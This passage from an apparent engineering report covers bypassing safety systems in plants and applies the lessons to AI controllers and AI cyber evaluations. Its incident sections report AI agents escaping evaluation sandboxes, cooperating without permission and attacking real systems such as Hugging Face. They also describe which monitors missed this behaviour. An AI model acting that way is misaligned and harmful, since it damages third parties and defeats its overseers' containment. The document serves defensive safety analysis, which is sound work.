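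A ban also doesn't remove the crew's motive for bypassing a safeguard. A technician who has no permitted way to silence a faulty sensor may fit a wire across its terminals, so that operators in the control room see a healthy reading. Nobody has assessed the risk, no date is set for removing the wire, and the next shift doesn't know about it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows bypasses but tells designers to minimise the need for them while the plant is running, and sets rules for those that remain.

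### What eight hours a month costs

Suppose technicians bypass the reactor's trip for eight hours a month and put nothing in its place. That makes 96 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 1.1 per cent. The trip fails in every excursion during those hours and in 0.005 of the others, so its total PFD is

0.011 × 1 + 0.989 × 0.005 = 0.016.

With 0.5 excursions a year, damage occurs about once in 125 years instead of once in 400. Over a 20-year working life, the chance of damage rises from about 5 to about 15 per cent. The trip also drops from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1, although its equipment is as reliable as before. To stay in SIL 2, the company would have to keep unprotected bypasses below about 44 hours a year.

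| Bypass | Share of excursions that cause damage | Damage about once in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 400 years |
| 8 hours a month, temporary protection as good as the trip | 0.005 | 400 years |
| 8 hours a month, temporary protection that works 9 times in 10 | 0.006 | 330 years |
| 8 hours a month, no temporary protection | 0.016 | 125 years |
| The same, with excursions ten times as frequent during the bypass | 0.10 | 17 years |

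The last row matters because plants tend to need bypasses in unusual conditions, such as a start-up or a repair. At those times, temperatures are changing, people are working on the equipment, and the controller may be receiving readings that have rarely occurred before. An average excursion rate taken from steady running can therefore badly understate the danger.

Forgotten bypasses add to the planned ones. If technicians forget to end one bypass in 100, and nobody notices until the next month's work, the twelve bypasses a year add

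12 × 0.01 × 730 ≈ 88 hours

of unprotected running a year on average, almost as much as the planned 96.

### The steps of a controlled bypass

Suppose the reactor's temperature sensor has become unreliable and a technician wants to replace it without shutting down. A controlled bypass might go as follows:

1. The technician requests the bypass in writing, naming the part, the reason and the hours needed.
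2. An engineer assesses the risk. This includes checking which other bypasses are in force, since two that are acceptable separately may together leave the vessel with no protection.
3. The safety engineer, who does not answer to the production manager, approves or refuses the request.
4. The technician connects a temporary sensor to the trip logic and shows that it can close the valves' control circuit. Only then does the bypass of the old sensor begin.
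5. A light in the control room stays on throughout, and each shift tells the next about the bypass.
6. The approval covers eight hours. An extension needs a new approval from the same engineer.
7. A timer outside the AI controller ends the bypass if nobody has done so.
8. A second person checks that the new sensor reads correctly and can trip the reactor, then removes the temporary one and closes the record.

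Several of these steps come from the Bureau of Indian Standards text. Key locks or passwords must protect bypass switches, and an alarm or operating procedure must alert the operator to any bypass. Operators must learn how each switch works and when they may use it. Bypasses must leave the alarms and manual shutdown working, so that a person can still see a problem and stop the plant. After the protective system is first validated, all bypasses must be back in their normal position before the hazards are present.

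The text lets each company decide which people and departments are responsible. It is good practice for someone outside production to approve bypasses, for the same reason that someone outside production should control a trigger threshold. Only about one in 2,190 unprotected eight-hour bypasses coincides with an excursion, so a production manager could approve one every month for a whole career and probably never see an accident. The manager would then have reason to think bypasses are harmless, even though they triple the risk in this example.

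### How good must the temporary protection be?

If a fault disables a protective function that has no backup, the Bureau of Indian Standards text allows the plant to keep running during the repair on two conditions. Temporary measures must reduce the risk at least as much as the function did when it was working, and the repair must finish within the time assumed in the reliability calculation. If the repair takes longer, the plant must move to a safe state.

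The first condition is hard to meet by relying on people. The reactor's trip reduces the risk by a factor of 200, while the operator in the earlier example failed to stop 28 per cent of excursions, which reduces the risk by a factor of less than four. A temporary sensor can come much closer to the original protection. If the valves need repair, a sensor won't help, and the safest choice may be to shut the reactor down for the eight hours.

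These conditions apply to a function that the plant needs only occasionally. If a function is in continuous use and has no backup, the text allows no time for repair, and the system must go straight to the safe state when a fault is detected. The gate on the customer database is close to continuous use because it receives ten dangerous commands a day. About three would get through in eight hours without the gate, so the company should stop the agent while engineers repair it.

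A bypass reduces protection much less when the equipment is redundant. Suppose the reactor has three temperature sensors, any two of which can trip it, and a technician removes one for repair. A software setting determines how the logic counts the missing sensor. If it counts as a vote to trip, either remaining sensor can trip the reactor alone. If it counts as healthy, both remaining sensors must work. With the figures used earlier for voting, the PFD during the repair is 0.0011 in the first case and 0.019, about 17 times higher, in the second.

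### Expiry, and keeping the controller out

Automatic expiry needs some care. If the timer reactivates the trip while the sensor is still disconnected, the reactor may shut down and lose 12 hours of production. A warning 30 minutes beforehand gives the crew time to finish or to ask for an extension. A timer also cannot reconnect a cable or open a hand valve that somebody closed. For physical bypasses like these, expiry should start an orderly shutdown unless a second person has confirmed the return to service. (Equipment that technicians leave disabled after a test is a related problem for the next section.)

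Some crews keep extending a bypass until it becomes a permanent change to the plant's design. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires an analysis of how any modification affects safety, and proper authorisation before work on it begins. A reasonable rule is to treat a bypass as a modification after its second extension.

The AI controller should have no part in bypassing a safeguard. The same text warns that if operators select a bypass through the ordinary control system, a fault in that system can disable the protection. The control system then becomes safety-related itself. A bypass button on the AI controller's screen would make the controller safety-related in the same way, even if the controller never activated the bypass.

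### What nuclear plants require

IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is stricter. US regulations incorporate its 1991 edition, which has separate rules for operating bypasses and maintenance bypasses.

An operating bypass suppresses a function that would interfere with operation in the plant's current state, such as a low-pressure trip during start-up. The safety system itself must block the bypass when conditions don't permit it. If conditions stop permitting the bypass while it is active, the system must automatically remove it, restore the permitted conditions or start the protective action. The pump's start-up bypass could likewise end automatically as soon as the pressure rises, so an operator wouldn't have to remember to remove it.

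A maintenance bypass takes equipment out of service for testing or repair. The rest of the system must still be able to perform its function, even if one more component fails. A plant with four channels, any two of which can trip it, meets this requirement with one channel removed. IEEE 603 makes an exception for arrangements with only two channels, if the removal is too short to affect reliability significantly. The example reactor has only one trip, so it could not meet the requirement.

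The control room must also display every maintenance bypass continuously. The display must come on automatically if such a bypass is expected more than once a year while the safety system is needed. The reactor's monthly bypass would qualify, so nobody should have to remember to switch on its light.

### The inhibited alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. The US Coast Guard's investigation report (2011) lists the bypassing of gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems among the safety failings on board.

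The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told the official inquiry that the general alarm was "inhibited". Sensors still detected gas and showed it on a panel on the bridge, but no longer set off the alarm throughout the rig. Someone had to sound it by hand, and witnesses said that happened only after the first explosion. Williams said he had discovered the setting about a year earlier. When he asked why, he learned that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. He also testified that a supervisor had told him another device, meant to cut electrical power in the driller's cabin if gas got in, had been in bypass for five years.

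Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the manual setting was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice, because people on the bridge were monitoring hundreds of alarms. A manual alarm can be reasonable when the crew has time to interpret the panel. Here many gas alarms arrived within minutes, and the bridge crew had to decide what they meant before warning anyone. It is uncertain whether an automatic alarm would have saved the 11 workers who died, who were in the drilling areas as the crew struggled to control the well.

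The false alarms were a real problem, and inhibiting the general alarm let people sleep. A controlled bypass would have had an end date, by which the company would have had to either repair the sensors that caused the false alarms or justify a permanent change.

### The Uber test car

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had a factory-fitted system for collision warnings and emergency braking. Uber had set that system to switch off whenever its own software was driving.

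According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report (2019), the technical reasons for this were that the Volvo radar could interfere with Uber's radar, and that two systems that both controlled the brakes might give conflicting commands. But Uber's software was designed to hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid false alarms. It first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

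The operator in the driving seat was therefore the last protection. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors.

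Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The results suggest that the bypass removed a protection that would probably have saved her life, though Volvo was testing its own product. After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo system on during automated driving and went back to two operators in each car.

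Uber did not meet the industrial rule, because it replaced an automatic brake with a person without showing that the person was equally reliable. The experiments on automation bias described earlier give good reason to doubt that the person was.

### Why AI developers remove safeguards

Before releasing a model, developers want to know how dangerous it could be without safeguards. If a filter blocks every request to attack a computer, a test measures the filter and reveals little about the model. OpenAI therefore estimates a model's maximum cyber abilities without the classifiers (automated filters) that block risky requests from its customers. Banning such tests would have a similar drawback to banning tests of the reactor's trip. Developers would not know what the model could do if an attacker got past its safeguards.

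Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that running these evaluations without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Containment is the compensating measure, and it normally consists of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no route to the internet. In 2026, both companies disclosed that containment had failed.

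Cyber evaluations also resemble a plant start-up, because they remove protection when dangerous behaviour is most likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that these tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. The risk is greater with tasks that a model cannot solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation involved, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that its agents discussed with each other without permission during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed.

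### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off the classifiers, instructions and automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products. It was also not running the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, although it already used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work. The remaining safeguards were the sandbox and general security monitoring.

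The agents got out of the sandbox and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

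- In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of these evaluations. The people on call advised that it did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found.
- On 7 July, the cyber evaluations resumed. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

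The restart on 7 July went ahead without adequate verification. OpenAI had repaired the known faults, but the leaders responsible for the response did not understand that the agents were working together, so the repairs did not address the behaviour that had broken the equipment. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents returned to the internet.

The company also removed more protection than the test required. A classifier that refuses cyber tasks has to be off because it would hide the ability being tested, but a monitor that only watches and alerts a person would barely affect the result. Under the industrial rule that a bypass must leave the alarms working, the monitor would have stayed on. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate is for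 the August system, in place after the company had studied the incident, so the July version might have done less well.

In another test after the incident, the production instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A protective function with that effect would reach the SIL 2 band. But OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary, and the effect depends partly on the model following its instructions, so this reduction should not count as independent protection.

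By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. High-risk tests run behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that the failure of one should not give the model a way out. The company is also writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. Lower-risk cyber evaluations did not restart automatically, and each type of work needs its own review. OpenAI is building a system that will end an evaluation by default if paged staff do not respond.

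### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs from its own records. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were running without the usual classifiers and monitoring, in environments that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that these environments had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between them had left the connection open.

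In the most serious case by outcome, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

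The open connection had therefore been causing harm for about six months before anybody looked for it. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it checked only a sample of the records afterwards. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random check of one record in ten would have had only a 47 per cent chance of including any of the six, and would have found the problem only after the damage. Sampling can help a company learn from its evaluations, but the company still needs protection that acts while they are running.

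Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the prompts had told the models that they had no internet access and the models wrote that they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it withdrew much of that explanation and attributed the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model dismisses evidence that its targets are real, and partly to recklessness. When researchers replayed the most worrying case and made this evidence clearer, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

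The model's own restraint is weak protection in these conditions. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, which lowers the risk by a factor of only about three. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict behaviour on real systems.

Anthropic also tested which safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. The classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A checking model that reads the first model's explanation has the same weakness. A monitor on network traffic would not, since a connection to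 an outside address looks the same regardless of the model's reasoning.

Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records, and has since resumed them under new rules. It admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. In its own evaluations, a live classifier now blocks an attempt to escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has asked partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept similar conditions.

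### A bypass procedure for AI evaluations

Both companies' new practices are close to the reactor's procedure. The table combines them with a few rules from industrial practice, such as the end date and independent approval.

| Step | Reactor sensor | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Bypass one sensor | Remove only the safeguards that would hide the ability under test |
| Approval | Safety engineer outside production | Security or safety lead outside the team that needs the result |
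| Temporary protection | Second sensor on the same trip logic | Sealed sandbox, separate network controls and a live monitor that can end the run |
| Check before starting | Temporary sensor can trip the reactor | Test that no route to the internet is open, and that the tasks have solutions |
| Indication | Light in the control room | Live list of every run without safeguards, visible to the security team |
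| Time limit | Eight hours | Access to the unprotected model expires on a fixed date |
| Return to service | Second person tests the new sensor | Someone confirms that access has ended and reviews the records |

The check before starting deserves most attention, because an open connection stays open for every run. Suppose one environment in 100 has such a connection by mistake, and ten runs in each evaluation try to use it. A live monitor that catches 90 per cent of attempts would miss at least one of the ten with a probability of

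1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65,

assuming that its misses are unrelated. If the first alarm stops the whole evaluation and not just the run that caused it, and the attempts come one after another, harm occurs only if the monitor misses the first attempt, which has a probability of 0.1. A check that finds 90 per cent of open connections in advance would also reduce the number of faulty environments from one in 100 to one in 1,000. Using both, about one evaluation in 10,000 would let an attempt through, compared with one in 100 with neither.

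Anthropic asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. The model should be told to stop and report if it succeeds. A failed attempt does not prove that the sandbox is sealed, because the model may find a way out during one of the thousands of later runs. The trial works best alongside separate network controls.

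Prompts should also state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If a claim turns out to be false, the model may conclude that whatever it finds must be part of the exercise. A plant has the same problem when a pipe is labelled as isolated but isn't.

Some evaluations need internet access, which also removes part of the containment. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 this access in the test that led to the incident described in the previous section. For unreleased models, Anthropic now says it will first work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its agreed scope. If they can't, under the industrial rule they would not run the test.

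### Debug modes, trusted users and emergency access

Companies also remove safeguards in everyday work, often without calling it a bypass. Suppose the gate on the customer database blocks a harmless command and an engineer switches it to a debug mode that records dangerous commands but lets them through. The engineer can find the fault just as well by running the agent on a copy of the database. If the problem appears only on the live system, the debug mode should allow one type of command for an hour and then switch itself off. The agent must not be able to edit the setting.

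Debug modes can also stay on by accident, for example when a developer copies an old configuration into a new project. Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection than its new rules require. The safest design makes full protection the default and requires new approval to reduce it, so a missing or outdated setting leaves the safeguards on.

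A trusted-user exemption gives certain people access to a model with fewer restrictions. Security researchers may need one to study malicious code, and Anthropic gives some partners models with reduced cyber safeguards. The exemption is granted because a particular person is trusted, but anyone who gets into that person's account can use it. Suppose a company has 200 exempt users, and thieves take over 1 per cent of the accounts each year. If the exemptions are permanent, the thieves gain two exempt accounts a year. If each exemption lasts only the 30 days a year that the user needs it, they gain about one every six years. Monitoring should continue in either case, because the system can stop blocking a user's requests and still monitor them. The AI should never qualify as a trusted user on the basis of its own reported confidence, for the reason given in the section on monitors.

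Emergency access is for situations where normal approval would take too long. An on-call engineer might break a digital seal to obtain a powerful password that expires after an hour. Breaking the seal immediately alerts the security team and leads to a review the next day. Anyone using emergency access should be able to add protection alone, for example by stopping an agent, but should need a second person to remove protection, even at night.

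In most emergencies, a company can give the extra authority to a person instead of the AI. If the payment gate blocks an urgent, legitimate payment on a Sunday, an authorised employee can check the bank details and pay that one invoice by hand. The gate stays closed to the AI, so nobody has to remember to close it again on Monday.

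## Testing that each path works

The reactor's PFD of 0.005 assumes that technicians test the trip once a year and find every hidden failure. Many tests find only some of the failures, and technicians can leave the trip disabled if they don't finish a test properly. Escalation paths, bypass timers and restart rules need tests too, because they can also stop working without anyone noticing.

### From the sensor to the valves

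A **proof test** is a periodic test for hidden failures in a protective function. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires a written procedure that describes every step and covers the whole function, from the sensor through the logic unit to the valves. For the reactor, a technician could heat the temperature sensor in a bath to 225 °C. The logic unit should then close the raw-material valves, open the cooling and sound the alarm. The technician should also measure the flow in the pipe, because a valve can leak even when its indicator shows it is closed.

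Testing a valve may require a shutdown, while testing a sensor may not, so the text allows different intervals for different parts. But separate tests can miss a mismatch between two working parts. Suppose the sensor's signal rises from 0 to 100 per cent as the temperature goes from 0 to 300 °C, but an engineer has programmed the logic unit for a range of 0 to 250 °C. At 225 °C the sensor sends a 75 per cent signal, which the logic unit reads as 187.5 °C. The trip fires only when the signal reaches 90 per cent, which the logic unit reads as 225 °C although the true temperature is 270 °C. The vessel would be destroyed at 240 °C, before the trip fired, even though the sensor, the logic unit and the valves would each pass a separate test.

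If a plant has to test the parts on different days, the tests should overlap. The sensor test should end with the temperature that the logic unit displays, and the valve test should begin with a command from the logic unit. *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) sets out a five-stage process for writing test procedures.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating software agents and related systems. It concludes that tests must cover whole sequences of actions, because failures often arise from the way an agent's planning, memory and tools work together. An agent may also act differently each time it starts from the same situation, so testers have to define which variations are acceptable. The study did not assess the quality of the papers it mapped.

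### What an incomplete test misses

**Proof-test coverage** is the share of hidden dangerous failures that a test can find. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons why it is often below 100 per cent:

- testing would destroy the part, as with a canister of explosion-suppressing powder
- technicians cannot test the part in the usual way while the plant is running
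- the test would expose workers to pressure, toxic material or another hazard
- no direct test exists for some kinds of failure
- the method is inadequate, for example because it misses a dead channel when a second channel still works.

Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, give formulas for this situation. For a single channel, their approximation splits the failures into two groups. Let E be the coverage of the ordinary test, λ the failure rate, τ the time between ordinary tests and L the time between full overhauls, which find everything. Then

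average PFD ≈ Eλτ/2 + (1 − E)λL/2.

Suppose the reactor's yearly test finds 60 per cent of hidden failures, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The PFD is

0.6 × 0.01 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 0.01 × 10/2 = 0.003 + 0.020 = 0.023.

| Test policy | Average PFD |
|---|---|
| Yearly test finds everything | 0.005 |
| Yearly test finds 60%, overhaul every ten years | 0.023 |
| The same test twice a year | 0.0215 |
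| Yearly test finds 60%, overhaul every five years | 0.013 |
| Yearly test finds 90%, overhaul every ten years | 0.0095 |

Running an incomplete test more often barely helps, because it misses the same failures each time. A better test or an earlier overhaul helps much more.

The PFD of 0.023 puts the trip in the SIL 1 band. If the trip has a hidden failure, an excursion will probably destroy the vessel within ten years, so multiplying the PFD by the excursion rate overstates the rate of damage. The earlier formula for frequent demands gives a rate of about once in 220 years, compared with once in 470 years if the yearly test finds every hidden failure.

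A plant can estimate coverage from its own records. In a worked example by Brissaud and colleagues, oxygen sensors get a simple check after three, six and nine months and a full test at the end of the year. Over 96 sensor-years, the simple checks find 16 failures and the full tests find 35. The simple checks find 31 per cent of the 51 failures, but they can only find those that occur in the first nine months of each year. Correcting for this gives a coverage of 16/51 × 12/9, or 42 per cent.

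The timing of tests can also matter. The example has six sensors, any two of which can do the job. Moving the three checks to 4.8, 7.8 and 10.1 months reduces the PFD by about 10 per cent at no extra cost. Failures that the checks miss build up during the year, so the system has less redundancy towards the end and benefits from having checks closer together then. For a single channel like the reactor's trip, evenly spaced tests are best.

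### The closed valves at Three Mile Island

When the main feedwater pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979, emergency pumps started automatically. They were supposed to send water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, but a closed valve on each of the two lines blocked the flow.

An article from the American Institute of Physics quotes the report of the presidential commission led by John Kemeny. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps were running but missed two lights showing that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valves and open them. The plant's licence did not allow it to run with those valves closed.

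Staff had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test of the emergency pumps. The commission could not establish why the valves were closed during the accident. Staff may never have reopened them after the test, or somebody may have closed them by mistake later. The commission also found that staff did not systematically check valve positions when shifts changed. It concluded that the eight minutes without water did not significantly affect the outcome, though they added to the operators' confusion.

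A running pump is poor evidence that water is reaching the steam generator, so a test should measure the flow at the far end of the pipe. Closing both lines for one test removed both protections at once. Staff could have tested one line, reopened it and checked it before closing the other.

Suppose the reactor's technicians leave the trip disabled after one test in 200, and nobody notices until the next test. This adds 0.005 to the PFD, doubling it to 0.01. Testing twice a year halves the part of the PFD due to equipment failures, but the added 0.005 remains, because each test corrects the previous mistake and has the same chance of introducing a new one. A second person who catches nine in ten of these mistakes would reduce the 0.005 to 0.0005.

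Operations Engineer's *testing of safety systems* warns that the bypasses used in a test can include valves out in the plant and devices that jam a valve in position, as well as key switches. The second person therefore needs a list of every bypass used.

### A test programme for an AI-controlled system

A yearly proof test covers only the trip. The table adds tests for the other paths, with pass criteria for the example reactor.

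| Test | What testers do | Pass criterion | What a pass cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run thousands of excursions on a computer model | The vessel never exceeds 240 °C, even in the fastest runaway with the sensor reading 5 °C low | Whether the model matches the real chemistry and equipment |
| Hardware in the loop | Connect the real trip logic to the simulated vessel | The logic trips at 225 °C whatever commands the controller sends | Whether the plant's own sensor and valves work |
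| Fault injection | Freeze a sensor, cut a cable or send an impossible reading | Every single fault causes a trip, or raises an alarm while the trip still works | The effect of faults that nobody listed, and of most combinations |
| Loss of power and network | Cut each supply in turn, then restore it | Raw material stops, cooling continues on back-up power, and the plant stays tripped when the supply returns | The effect of partial failures, such as a network that loses every third message |
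| Peak load | Send commands and alarms at twice the highest recorded rate | Every alarm meets its deadline and no command skips a check | What happens at higher loads |
| Unannounced drill | Send a realistic warning at a random time | The right person completes the right action before the deadline | How people behave in real danger |
| Missed response | Stop the reply to a drill from getting through | The default action starts at the deadline | Whether staff would have answered |
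| Bypass expiry | Let an approved bypass run out | The trip works again on time, or an orderly shutdown begins | Whether somebody has fitted an unrecorded bypass |
| Restart | Let the controller try to resume feeding after a trip | The valves stay closed until a person resets the trip | Whether that person found the real cause |
| Retest | Repeat the affected tests after each model or permission change | The same criteria, with new test cases | How the next version will behave |

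**Hardware-in-the-loop** testing runs real equipment against a simulated plant. A computer sends artificial sensor signals to the trip logic and calculates how the vessel would respond to the logic's commands, so engineers can test a runaway without risking a real vessel. They should sometimes replace the AI controller with a program that sends the worst possible commands, because the trip has to work with any controller.

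**Fault injection** means deliberately causing faults to see how the system responds. Testing each fault on its own is usually practical, but testing every combination is not. Fifty possible faults form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Testers can start with combinations that share a cause, such as all the faults that would follow from a fire in one electronics cabinet.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires several of these tests before a protective system enters service. They cover bypasses, resets, manual shutdown, invalid sensor readings, and the loss and return of utilities such as electricity. Testers must also confirm that the ordinary control system does not interfere with the protective system.

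Testing at peak load is especially important with software agents. Suppose the gate on the customer database takes two milliseconds to check a command, so it can handle 500 a second. If agents send 600 a second, the backlog grows by 100 commands every second. After a minute, 6,000 commands are waiting and a new one waits 12 seconds. Some software is set to let a request through if the checker takes too long to reply. That setting would remove the protection when the agents are busiest, and a test at 400 commands a second would not reveal it.

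### Testing escalation, bypass expiry and restart

In an escalation drill, testers should measure the time from the trigger to the completed action. Suppose the reactor's operator acknowledges an alarm after 30 seconds but then takes six minutes to find the right screen and halve the feed. A record of acknowledgements would show a fast response, even though the operator missed the five-minute deadline. The drill should also fail if the alarm reaches someone who has no authority to reduce the feed or whose login no longer works.

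The average response time can hide failures. If ten drills take two minutes each and two take ten minutes, the average is about 3.3 minutes, well within the deadline, even though one drill in six missed it. The rule's default action has to cover those cases, so it needs its own test in which no one replies.

Frequent drills can lead people to doubt real alarms. With one drill a month and one real excursion every two years, 24 of every 25 warnings are drills. Staff should therefore carry out the full response each time and learn only afterwards whether it was a drill. A coordinator outside the control room needs a way to call off the drill if a real emergency begins.

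To test bypass expiry, technicians can set a short time limit and let it pass. They must then trip the function, because a bypass light that has gone out doesn't prove that the sensor is working again. They can also restart the timer's computer during the bypass to check whether the timer keeps the original start time. If it starts again from zero after each restart, an eight-hour bypass could last for days. Unrecorded bypasses, such as a wire across two terminals, have no timer, so technicians have to look for them. The standard requires periodic visual inspections for unauthorised modifications.

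For the payment agent, a restart test could use dummy bank accounts. Testers stop the agent with payments in the queue, at the bank and in a scheduled job, then let it try to resume. The agent passes if no payment leaves before someone approves the restart and no invoice is paid twice afterwards.

### Retesting after a change

The standard requires a full proof test after any change to the trip's own logic, unless a review and partial tests confirm that the change was correct. Updating the AI controller doesn't alter the reactor's fixed trip, so the last proof test of the valves remains valid. Engineers still need to remeasure the rate of excursions and the error rates of any learned monitor.

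A permission change can matter more than a new model. Suppose the company lets the payment agent issue refunds. Testers should check that the gate blocks refunds to suspicious accounts, that cancelling the agent's credentials also stops refunds, and that the emergency procedure finds refunds already waiting at the bank. The old payment tests don't cover refunds, so they would pass even if all three checks failed.

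There is little research on how long test results remain valid. In the mapping study by Mirto and colleagues, 105 of the 262 papers dealt mainly with agents' behaviour and only 14 with changes over time, such as drift and updates. Until better methods exist, a company can give each result an expiry date and treat the result as invalid sooner if the model, its tools or its permissions change. If a vendor can update the model remotely, the company should keep using a fixed version until it has tested the new one.

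### How many tests a claim needs

If a protective function fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, the chance of passing 300 tests in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. Testers who see 300 passes and no failures can therefore claim a failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For small p, claiming a failure rate below p with the same confidence takes about 3/p tests without a failure.

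| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test a month | Time at 1,000 tests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 2.4 years | 42 minutes |
| Below 1% | 299 | 25 years | 7 hours |
| Below 0.5% | 598 | 50 years | 14 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 years | 3 days |

One failure raises the number needed for the 1 per cent claim from 299 to 473.

Monthly drills can support only modest claims about human reliability. Twelve successful drills in a year show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 22 per cent. Supporting HSE's typical operator failure rate of 10 per cent would take almost two and a half years of successful drills, and any change of staff or procedure in that time would weaken the evidence.

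The tests must also be independent. Opening and closing the reactor's valves 300 times in one day shows that they work that day, but gives little evidence about rust that takes six months to form. Engineers therefore calculate the trip's PFD from failure records of many similar parts over many years. For a software gate, testers might write 30 dangerous commands and make 100 small variations of each. If the gate treats all variations of a command alike, the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 30, which supports a failure rate below about 10 per cent.

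Finally, the tests must resemble the demands the monitor will face in service. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time after small changes in wording. A monitor built on such a model might pass 3,000 neatly written tests but fail on the untidy commands that agents actually produce.

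Even a low failure rate may be too high for a busy system. The database gate receives ten dangerous commands a day, so a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means one failure every 100 days. To claim less than one failure in ten years, testers would need about 110,000 independent failure-free tests.

Repeating the whole series until it succeeds also makes the result meaningless. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, a tester who runs a series of 300 tests ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one series with no failures. Testers should set the number of tests in advance and keep the results of every attempt.

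### The one-in-a-billion certificate

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate for AI systems in high-risk uses. A public authority would set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions the certificate covers. The developer would then test the system within that range, without needing access to the model's internals.

The example is a car's emergency-braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. The test starts with a photograph that the model classifies correctly and makes randomly altered copies, for example by adding glare or noise. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores to estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer. After repeating this for many photographs, it averages the estimates and adds a safety margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, a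 general statistical bound.

The target comes from aviation: a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per operating hour, with 99 per cent confidence. The paper points out that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but it doesn't give the number. If testers simply counted failures, they would need

ln(100)/10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion

independent trials without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more, because it doesn't take advantage of the fact that failures are rare. Even if the measured failure rate were zero, reducing the margin to 10⁻⁹ would take

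ln(100)/[2 × (10⁻⁹)²] ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

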